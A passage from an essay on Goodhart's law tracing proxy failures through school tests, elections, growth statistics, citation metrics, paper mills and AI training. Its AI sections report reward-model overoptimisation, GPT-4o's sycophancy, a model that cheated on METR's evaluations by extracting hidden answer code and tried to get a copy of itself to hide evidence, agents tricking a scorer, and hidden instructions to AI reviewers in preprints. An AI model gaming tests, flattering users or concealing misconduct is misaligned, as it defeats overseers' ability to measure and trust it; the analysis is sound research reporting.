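The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended test-based accountability to every American state. It required annual tests in reading and mathematics for most year groups and penalised schools that repeatedly fell short. After what happened in Chicago, rising scores on these tests would have been weak evidence that pupils were learning more. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob therefore used a separate national assessment in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). It tests only a sample of pupils and carries no consequences for their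 schools, so teachers have little reason to drill for it.

Some states had introduced similar accountability in the 1990s, so the new law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared the change in scores in these states with the change in states where the policy was new. They found that by 2007 the law had raised mathematics scores among fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old, by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also found some gains in eighth-grade mathematics, mainly among weaker pupils, but none in fourth-grade reading.

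Mathematics depends more on school lessons than reading does, which might explain the difference. The result shows that schools do not respond to tests only with drill and cheating. It does not settle whether the law was good for education as a whole, because the comparison leaves out subjects such as history and music.

### Votes as a measure of good government

Elections put politicians under similar pressure. A party has to win votes to stay in office, but voters reward only what they can notice and connect with the government, and they can't notice a flood that a levee prevented.

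In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after disasters, but not where it had spent more on preparing for them. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and just under $200 million a year on preparedness.

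If a president moves $10 million from relief to preparedness, disaster victims receive $10 million less this year and the country avoids about $150 million of later damage. The president loses credit for the relief, while most of the benefit comes after the next election and goes unnoticed. The 15-to-1 figure is an average for past spending, so the return would presumably shrink if the government spent far more, but it could shrink a great deal before relief became the better use of the money.

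It is fairer to compare elected governments with rulers who do not have to win votes than with a government that always chooses the best policy. Elections fail here by the second standard, but no country can choose such a government. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan came close to the fairer comparison in a 2011 study of Brazilian mayors, who may serve no more than two terms in a row. In towns chosen at random for federal audits, mayors who could still stand for re-election had misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors in their final term. The researchers tried to account for other differences between the two groups, such as experience. The final-term mayors had also won elections before and might want another office later, so the study may understate the effect of elections.

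The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. China had neither competitive elections nor newspapers that could report hunger during its famine in 1959. Sen also observed that democratic India had done much less well against chronic undernourishment than against famine, because undernourishment kills people steadily without causing a crisis. This is the same bias that Healy and Malhotra found, in which elections push governments to respond to disasters that voters can see more than to prevent harm that voters overlook.

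Elections also let citizens remove a government without violence, which has value even when voters misjudge its record. Where voters reward the wrong policy, as they do on disaster preparedness, the evidence supports changing what voters know or how governments budget. It does not suggest that an unelected government would prepare better.

### Growth figures and business rankings

Rulers who do not need votes still want figures that make them look successful. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of the change in their lights at night. Lights measure economic activity only roughly, but a government cannot easily falsify them. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth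 by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 4 per cent would appear as 5.4 per cent. After twenty years at that rate, the economy would be 2.2 times its original size, but official statistics would show 2.9 times.

Martínez found that the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. It remained after he checked for many differences that might change how lights relate to output in autocracies, such as the goods their economies produce. If he is right, much of the gap comes from outright fraud, as in the grain reports of the Great Leap Forward.

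Governments could also rise in a ranking without falsifying anything. From the early 2000s, the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports compared the rules that companies faced in different countries, such as the time and cost of registering a business. The figures described a hypothetical standard company, usually in a country's largest city, and relied heavily on lawyers' understanding of the rules. India rose from 142nd place to 63rd in five years after its prime minister, Narendra Modi, made the ranking a priority. Reforms aimed at the ranking could save companies time, but they could also leave everything outside the measured procedures and cities unchanged. In 2015, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the reports with surveys of actual firms and found little relation between the official times and the times firms experienced.

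The people who compiled the ranking also came under pressure. In 2021 outside investigators hired by the World Bank reported that its staff had altered data on China for the 2018 edition, raising the country from 85th place to 78th. The bank's leaders were asking member governments for more capital at the time. The investigators also described irregularities in data on Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Their report implicated Kristalina Georgieva, a former chief executive of the bank, who denied wrongdoing. The bank ended *Doing Business* that September.

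### Why some targets worked

The English waiting-time targets had an advantage over the body count because shorter waits are part of what patients want. Staff who really shortened a wait did some good even if they ignored everything else. An enemy death helped the United States only if it brought the end of the war closer, and often it did not.

Propper and colleagues suggest that staff thought the targets worthwhile because almost everyone agreed that waits were too long. The government also announced the limits years in advance, which gave managers time to reorganise, and increased health spending. A hospital with more money can treat new patients faster without taking time from existing ones, just as a teacher can work extra hours on the tested skills without cutting other lessons. The eye clinic instead moved time from existing patients to new ones.

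How much each of these conditions mattered is unknown. England introduced tighter limits, public ratings and the threat of dismissal at the same time, so Propper and colleagues could not separate their effects. Severe sanctions may have produced both the extra admissions and some of the false records.

Successful targets are also easier to recognise when someone has collected figures that nobody was trying to improve. Discharge records showed that hospital waits had fallen, and the national school assessment showed that fourth-grade mathematics had improved, but satellite images showed that economic growth in autocracies was lower than reported. The American army had no comparable check on its body counts during the war. Even good independent figures miss what they don't cover, and neither the waiting times nor the death rates in England would have revealed the patients who went blind.

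## Scientific cases: publications, citations and AI-written papers

It can take decades to find out whether a piece of research was important, but universities and funders must decide now whom to hire and what to fund. Many therefore use the number of papers a scientist has published as a proxy for her contribution, and the number of citations to them as a proxy for how much other researchers have used her work. The h-index combines the two. An h-index of 20 means that 20 of a scientist's papers have at least 20 citations each. Committees also look at a journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers, although this is a poor guide to any single paper.

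These numbers matter because researchers compete for posts. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures for evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those hired in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had published 22.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of impact even when nobody is trying to raise them, because scientists sometimes cite one another for unscientific reasons. A review of why scientists cite one another, quoted in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021), concluded that citations are still a reliable measure of impact. It is harder to say what happens once careers and money depend on them.

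### Payment for papers

Chinese universities paid scientists directly for publishing papers. Around 1990 the physics department at Nanjing University began to offer 25 dollars for each paper in a journal covered by the Web of Science, a commercial index, and other universities copied the idea. In *Publish or impoverish*, Quan, Chen and Shu (2017) collected 168 such policies from 100 universities, dating from 1999 to 2016. Payments ranged from 30 to 165,000 dollars per paper. In 2016 a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author about 43,800 dollars on average, roughly five times a professor's average annual salary by the study's figures.

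One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal and collected more than half of the university's payments between 2004 and 2009. The papers reported new crystal structures he had found in his laboratory. The structures may have been correct, but slower and more ambitious research would have cost him money. He was in a similar position to the teacher who shifts her teaching time to the tested skills.

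Universities tried to correct this by changing what they paid for papers. Between 2002 and 2015, Zhejiang University raised its payment for a *Nature* or *Science* paper from 6,000 to 45,000 dollars and cut its payment for one in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that publishes far more papers, from 900 dollars to nothing. Such schemes rewarded prestige instead of volume, but most of them ranked journals by impact factor, which is also a proxy.

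The effect of the payments is uncertain. The number of Chinese papers in the Web of Science rose from 13,134 in 1995 to 232,070 in 2013, and Quan and colleagues call the policy a success because of this growth. But China's research spending rose more than thirtyfold over the same period, and Quan and colleagues did not test whether universities that paid more also published more. In February 2020 the Chinese ministries of education and science told universities to stop paying for individual papers and to rely less on paper counts. The pandemic was beginning then, so simply comparing output before and after the ban would not isolate its effect.

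In the 1990s the Australian government rewarded universities, rather than individual researchers, by distributing part of its research funding according to publication counts, with little regard to quality. Linda Butler, an Australian researcher, reported in 2003 that output had then risen most in journals with low citation impact. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar and two colleagues argued that she had paid too little attention to the impact of the research itself, which they thought had improved. Other scholars joined the debate but did not settle it. The case is stronger evidence that paying for publications raises their number than that it lowers their quality.

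### Citation thresholds in Italy

Italy's reform is a clearer test of gaming. A 2010 law required anyone seeking to become an associate or full professor to obtain national accreditation first. In the sciences, candidates normally had to exceed the median for professors already at that rank on two of three measures: articles, citations and the h-index. Self-citations counted, so candidates could raise both their citations and their h-index by citing themselves.

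Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national data. They calculated

inwardness = 100 × S / C

where C is the number of citations to a country's papers and S is the number of those that come from papers with an author in the same country. Unlike a count of self-citations, this measure also detects "citation clubs", in which colleagues agree to cite one another.

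Between 2000 and 2008 Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.2 points in ten other rich countries. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 in the other countries. After subtracting the other countries' rise and the 0.6-point gap from the earlier period, about 4.1 points of Italy's rise remain unexplained. International collaboration also raises inwardness, but Italy's collaboration did not increase unusually. Baccini and colleagues could not rule out that Italian scientists had begun to specialise in narrower topics, though it would be odd if they had all done so at the same time and scientists elsewhere had not.

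Abramo and colleagues criticised this measure, partly because it covered the humanities and social sciences, where the thresholds did not depend on citations. They followed 15,037 Italian science professors from 2008 to 2017 and counted only each professor's citations to their own papers. Self-citation rates were 9.5 per cent higher after the reform, allowing for differences such as the number of earlier papers and co-authors. The increase occurred in every discipline and varied with how much a professor stood to gain. Some of it may have been innocent, since professors who knew that citations counted may have taken more care to credit their own relevant work.

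D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the rise in self-citations*, found no significant problem among the Italians on a list of the world's 100,000 most cited scientists. These scientists have the least need to cite themselves, so both findings can be right.

The distortion seems to have been small. In a Norwegian study that Abramo and colleagues cite, self-citations made up 11 per cent of all citations. If the Italian share was similar, a 9.5 per cent rise in self-citations would raise a professor's total by about 1 per cent. That could lift a borderline candidate over a threshold, but it would hardly change the ranking of Italian scientists. Abramo and colleagues did not measure citation clubs, which would add to the distortion.

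The thresholds were also meant to curb favouritism, a purpose that critics of metrics tend to overlook. By 2001 the Italian word for an academic hiring competition, *concorso*, had become a byword abroad for rigging and nepotism. A numerical minimum makes it harder for a committee to appoint a protégé who has published almost nothing. Members of the accreditation committees had to pass thresholds too, and officials chose them by lot from those who did. Neither study tested whether favouritism declined, but a slightly inflated citation count may be less harmful than a rigged appointment.

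### How careful laboratories lose out

Italian professors knew the rules and could respond to them. Smaldino and McElreath aimed to show that rewarding output can damage research even if no scientist responds to the rewards, just as schools that drill their pupils can become more common without any teacher changing her methods.

Their model contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power W, the probability that it gets a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Careful work is slow, so the probability that a laboratory starts a new study in a given round is

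h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Effort also prevents false positives, which are positive results for false hypotheses. A laboratory gets a positive result for a false hypothesis with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and reject every negative one. The table shows what these formulas imply for a laboratory with a power of 0.8 over 1,000 rounds.

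| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies and the model keeps statistical power constant. But readers cannot tell which findings are true, and the chance that a given paper is right drops from 64 to 12 per cent. So the strong version of Goodhart's law applies if the goal is a literature that people can rely on.

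After each round one laboratory closes, usually an old one. The model then draws ten laboratories at random and copies the one that has earned the most credit for publications, occasionally with small changes to its methods. Smaldino and McElreath started all laboratories at an effort of 75 and ran the model for a million rounds. Effort fell sharply and false findings became much more common, although no laboratory cheated or changed its own methods.

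Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's published studies, under conditions that should have favoured careful work. Journals accepted every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for publishing it. Laboratories came to devote about 8 per cent of their studies to replication, but effort still collapsed. Fixing the share at 50 per cent only slowed the decline. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average. But the model copies the highest scorers, and those were the few careless laboratories that were lucky enough to escape a failed replication.

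The evidence from actual research is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite repeated appeals for larger samples. The result fits the idea that incentives influence researchers more than good advice does. However, the model predicts that methods will get worse, and the reviews show only that they did not get better. The model also assumes that success depends only on publication, although Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many committees try to judge the quality of candidates' work.

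### Papers for sale

Scientists who need publications can also buy them. Businesses called paper mills sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts, or a place on the author list, sometimes after a journal has accepted the paper. *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts the number of paper mills at more than 1,000, mainly in China, India, Russia, Britain and the United States.

*A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, written by members of an international working group, mentions one mill behind 450 papers by more than 800 scholars at 300 universities. It also cites an estimate that mills produced between 2 and 46 per cent of the manuscripts that journals received from 2019 to 2021, a range too wide to show how large the problem is. Reese Richardson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of suspected mill papers was growing much faster than the number of scientific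 papers overall. Better detection could account for part of that growth, because mills hide their work.

Fabricated papers are fraud, but the demand for them comes from the rewards for publishing. Few people would pay to be listed as an author of an invented study if it did not count towards a job, a bonus or a degree.

### AI and the number of papers

All these ways of raising a publication count used to take time or money, because somebody had to write the papers. Language models now save much of that time and money.

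In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints appeared between 2018 and June 2024 in three archives: arXiv, mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, for biology; and SSRN, for the social sciences. The researchers flagged abstracts whose wording resembled a language model's. They then compared how authors' output changed after their first flagged abstract with the output of similar authors who had none. Adopting a language model was associated with 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, 53 per cent more on bioRxiv and 60 per cent more on SSRN. The increases were largest, at up to 89 per cent, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who presumably saved the most time on writing in English.

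These figures may be too high. An author who posts five papers in one month gives the detector five chances to flag one, so the supposed date of adoption tends to fall in a productive period. The physicist Contaldi (2026) describes a critique by Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, who found that the method shows a gain even when the adoption dates are made up. Kusumegi and colleagues themselves say they have not established cause and effect.

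*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, estimates that AI use was higher in shorter papers, in crowded fields and among authors who often post preprints. This pattern fits the idea that pressure to publish encourages AI use, though prolific authors may also be quicker to try new tools.

Contaldi counted arXiv submissions, which avoids the problem of detecting AI text. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8 per cent a year from 2022 to late 2025, roughly the archive's historical rate, so early chatbots had no visible effect on the total. Growth jumped between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since December, these submissions have run 17 per cent above their trend.

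Submissions rose most in mathematics, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, while single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. About two-thirds of the growth came from more authors rather than more papers per author. The increase was generally smaller in fields that depend on experiments or observations, which an AI system cannot carry out with a computer alone.

Contaldi infers that AI caused the surge from its timing and its pattern across fields, but an unrelated change in the same fields could have caused it instead. His counts also don't measure how many important theorems the additional mathematics papers contain. An AI agent retrieved the data for his preprint, analysed them and wrote the first draft in less than four hours, work that he estimates would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

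### AI and the quality of papers

Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a proxy for quality, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

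Fluent technical prose used to require skill and time, so it was a rough sign that the authors had taken care. Now a language model can write it for any paper. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some editors to rely more on authors' reputations instead, which would hurt the newcomers and non-native speakers whom the models had helped.

The reversal does not prove that AI made any paper worse, because authors with weak results may use it more. Kusumegi and colleagues also found a benefit. After adopting language models, authors cited newer and less famous work, and in two of the three archives they cited more books.

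Evidence of declining quality is more direct for papers that use NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health and nutrition. Anyone can download the data, choose one possible cause and one disease, and test whether they are related. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) describe large numbers of such papers, many about conditions with several interacting causes. They warn that this approach also avoids the standard correction for running many tests. Without that correction, researchers testing 1,000 unrelated pairs at the usual 5 per cent threshold would find about 50 apparent links by chance. If journals preferred positive results, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model, those 50 would be the ones published.

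*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counts papers that tested the same pair of cause and disease as another paper, which helps to separate volume from quality. Papers based on the NHANES survey roughly doubled, from 2,535 in 2022 to 5,182 in 2024, while redundant ones rose from 12 to 198, or from 0.5 to 3.8 per cent of the total. Testing the same pair again on the same survey adds little, because the second test is not independent. The timing suggests that language models contributed, but the counts are not enough to establish how anyone wrote the papers.

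More papers also mean more work for reviewers, who are usually unpaid. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar NHANES manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. Some reviewers now use AI themselves. Contaldi cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI. A reviewer who has a language model write the review rewards whatever the model rates highly, and authors can find out what that is by running their drafts through the same model. In 2025 journalists found preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper.

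### New limits and better checks

Journals and archives have begun to make publishing somewhat harder again. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* is one journal's attempt to keep out duplicate papers and bad statistics based on public datasets. In May 2026, according to ETV Bharat (2026), arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text that they have plainly not checked, such as text that cites nonexistent papers. After the ban, a journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. The policy punishes carelessness, but it would not stop a worthless paper with genuine references.

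On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited everyone to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap. The archive had received 40,363 papers in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, which had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors send in many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (quoted in The Insider, 2026).

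The limit may reduce that burden without reducing the total much. Only 23.5 per cent of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so Contaldi reasons that the limit could have held back at most that share. By 23 October arXiv had received 14 per cent more papers than in the whole of October 2025. The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. But a mathematician working alone with three good results has to wait.

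AI can also help find bad papers. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest programs that verify claims and flag inconsistent methods, though they warn that such programs could cause new problems. Simple checks are the hardest to game. For example, if a program looks up every reference, authors can pass the check only by citing papers that exist.

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Authors can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step, so a fluent but faulty argument fails. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the theorem matters. If a university paid for each verified theorem, the theorems would be correct, but an AI system could produce thousands of trivial ones.

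## AI systems trained and tested on imperfect measures

Companies that build language models want answers that are correct, helpful and safe, but they cannot measure these qualities directly. They therefore train a model on a proxy score and judge the finished model by other scores.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers usually train a model. They first train it on sample answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals rate the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. People cannot rate every answer, so developers often train a second program, a reward model, to do it. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer and to give any new answer a numerical score.

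Here the goal is what people want, the proxy is the reward model's score, the regulator is the developer, and the agent is the language model.

This arrangement makes proxy failure much easier to study than it is in schools or hospitals. Researchers can restart the same model from the same point, increase the optimisation pressure in steps and change one thing at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the Hanoi rat hunt with a smaller bounty. The main obstacle is cost, since researchers would have to ask people to judge a huge number of answers to track progress towards the real goal.

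### An experiment with an artificial goal

To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the goal. They had this "gold" model compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the results to serve as proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the gold score while they raised the proxy score.

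They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they change the model itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling this is

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. If the original model's average gold score is set to zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

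best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α reflects how fast the goal improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation works against it. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the second returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The table shows the first curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

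| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing among ten answers brings most of the benefit, and choosing among more than about 150 leads to worse answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

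Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the decline, because the gold score would keep rising if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal mechanism, in which the proxy scores answers unlike any it learned from. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, so the proxy also gives high scores to answers that are far too long.

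Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

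The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on the same human judgements would probably have given this a high score too. The gold model and the proxies may also share errors, which would make the proxies look better than they are.

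### What later work changed

Later researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained models directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Others found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises this work and then examines how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data, a question the 2022 experiment left open.

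In their mathematical model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average improvement over the original model can be at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the term that contains M, allowing the model to move further from its starting point does not raise the limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better.

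The limit rises slowly with more data. If p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37 per cent, and doubling the limit would take about a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). With the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that additional data bring diminishing gains. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. But the goal was still an AI model's score, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new language model on the proxy.

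### The flattering version of GPT-4o

These experiments leave out the gap between people's ratings and what is good for them. That gap appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users. OpenAI reported that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

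For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the effect of the ratings alone is unknown.

The model did well in most of the tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. In its first public statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

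Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's published specification for its models, which has a section against flattery. OpenAI had therefore stated the goal in advance. The strong version of Goodhart's law fits by that standard, because OpenAI judged the new model worse than the old one even though trial users had liked it. OpenAI did not publish a measure of the harm to users.

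### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

AI systems can also exploit the tests that people use to judge them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had cheated in so many attempts that the estimate depended mainly on how the evaluators treated them. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

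| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as doing the work. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

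METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

In August 2026, METR and another research group investigated unauthorised actions that AI agents took during an OpenAI test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats.

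### Do more capable models exploit measures more?

A more capable model can find more ways to exploit a measure, but its training also affects whether it uses them. In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, the larger of two language models exploited the measure no more than the smaller one did. But the researchers thought both models were too weak to actively manipulate a measure, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

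METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. This is evidence that newer models can exploit tests more, but one model does not establish a trend, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

A lower detected rate of cheating in later models would be hard to interpret, because evaluators can count only the cheating they detect. Suppose one model cheats in 20 per cent of tasks and evaluators catch 90 per cent of those cases, so the detected rate is 18 per cent. If its successor cheats in 30 per cent of tasks but evaluators catch only half the cases, the detected rate falls to 15 per cent even though cheating has increased.

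METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it might worry more if future models showed much less of it. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If developers use a model's detected rate of cheating as a proxy for honesty and train the model to lower it, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of becoming more honest.

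### Developers and their benchmarks

Companies also compete on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The developer is the agent in this competition, and a score can mislead even if the model does not cheat.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model has to solve each problem without seeing the tests that check its solution. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after software engineers had screened the problems, and other developers widely adopted it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised them to stop reporting scores on it.

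OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems amount to about 82 of the 500 problems in the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. The true limit might be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

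Some models had also seen answers during training, so high scores partly reflected that exposure. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible.

This is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than it may seem. The faulty tests would have misjudged solutions even if nobody had cared about the score, so they are what John and colleagues call an open failure. Developers could also have trained on the answers by accident, since the projects are public and many companies use such code as training data. The audit does not establish how much of this exposure was deliberate.

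The evidence that developers pursued a score is stronger for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, ranks the models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models in the ranking.

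Choosing the best of several noisy scores favours lucky results, which is the regressional mechanism. *The Leaderboard Illusion* demonstrates this with a model submitted twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from such error.

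The size of the benefit is disputed. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested that testing many versions could add 50 points or more. LMArena replied that the simulations assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said the advantage disappears as users cast new votes on the published model. New votes should remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a version that suits the site's voters better than it suits other users.

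To estimate that advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of a fixed rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from the site. They also ran MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
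| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The success rate on Arena questions more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or declined slightly. LMArena pointed out that an AI model rather than human voters had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a model would rise in the actual ranking. The training may also have made the model more useful to people who ask such questions. The results fit the weak version of Goodhart's law better than the strong one, because a large gain on one measure brought no general improvement but did little harm.

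LMArena said that if more than ten versions of a model had been tested in parallel before release, it would label the model's score provisional until users had cast another 2,000 votes. The extra votes would reduce the effect of luck on the score, but developers could still tune their models to the voters' tastes.

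## What AI use has done to measures in schools, hiring, firms and persuasion

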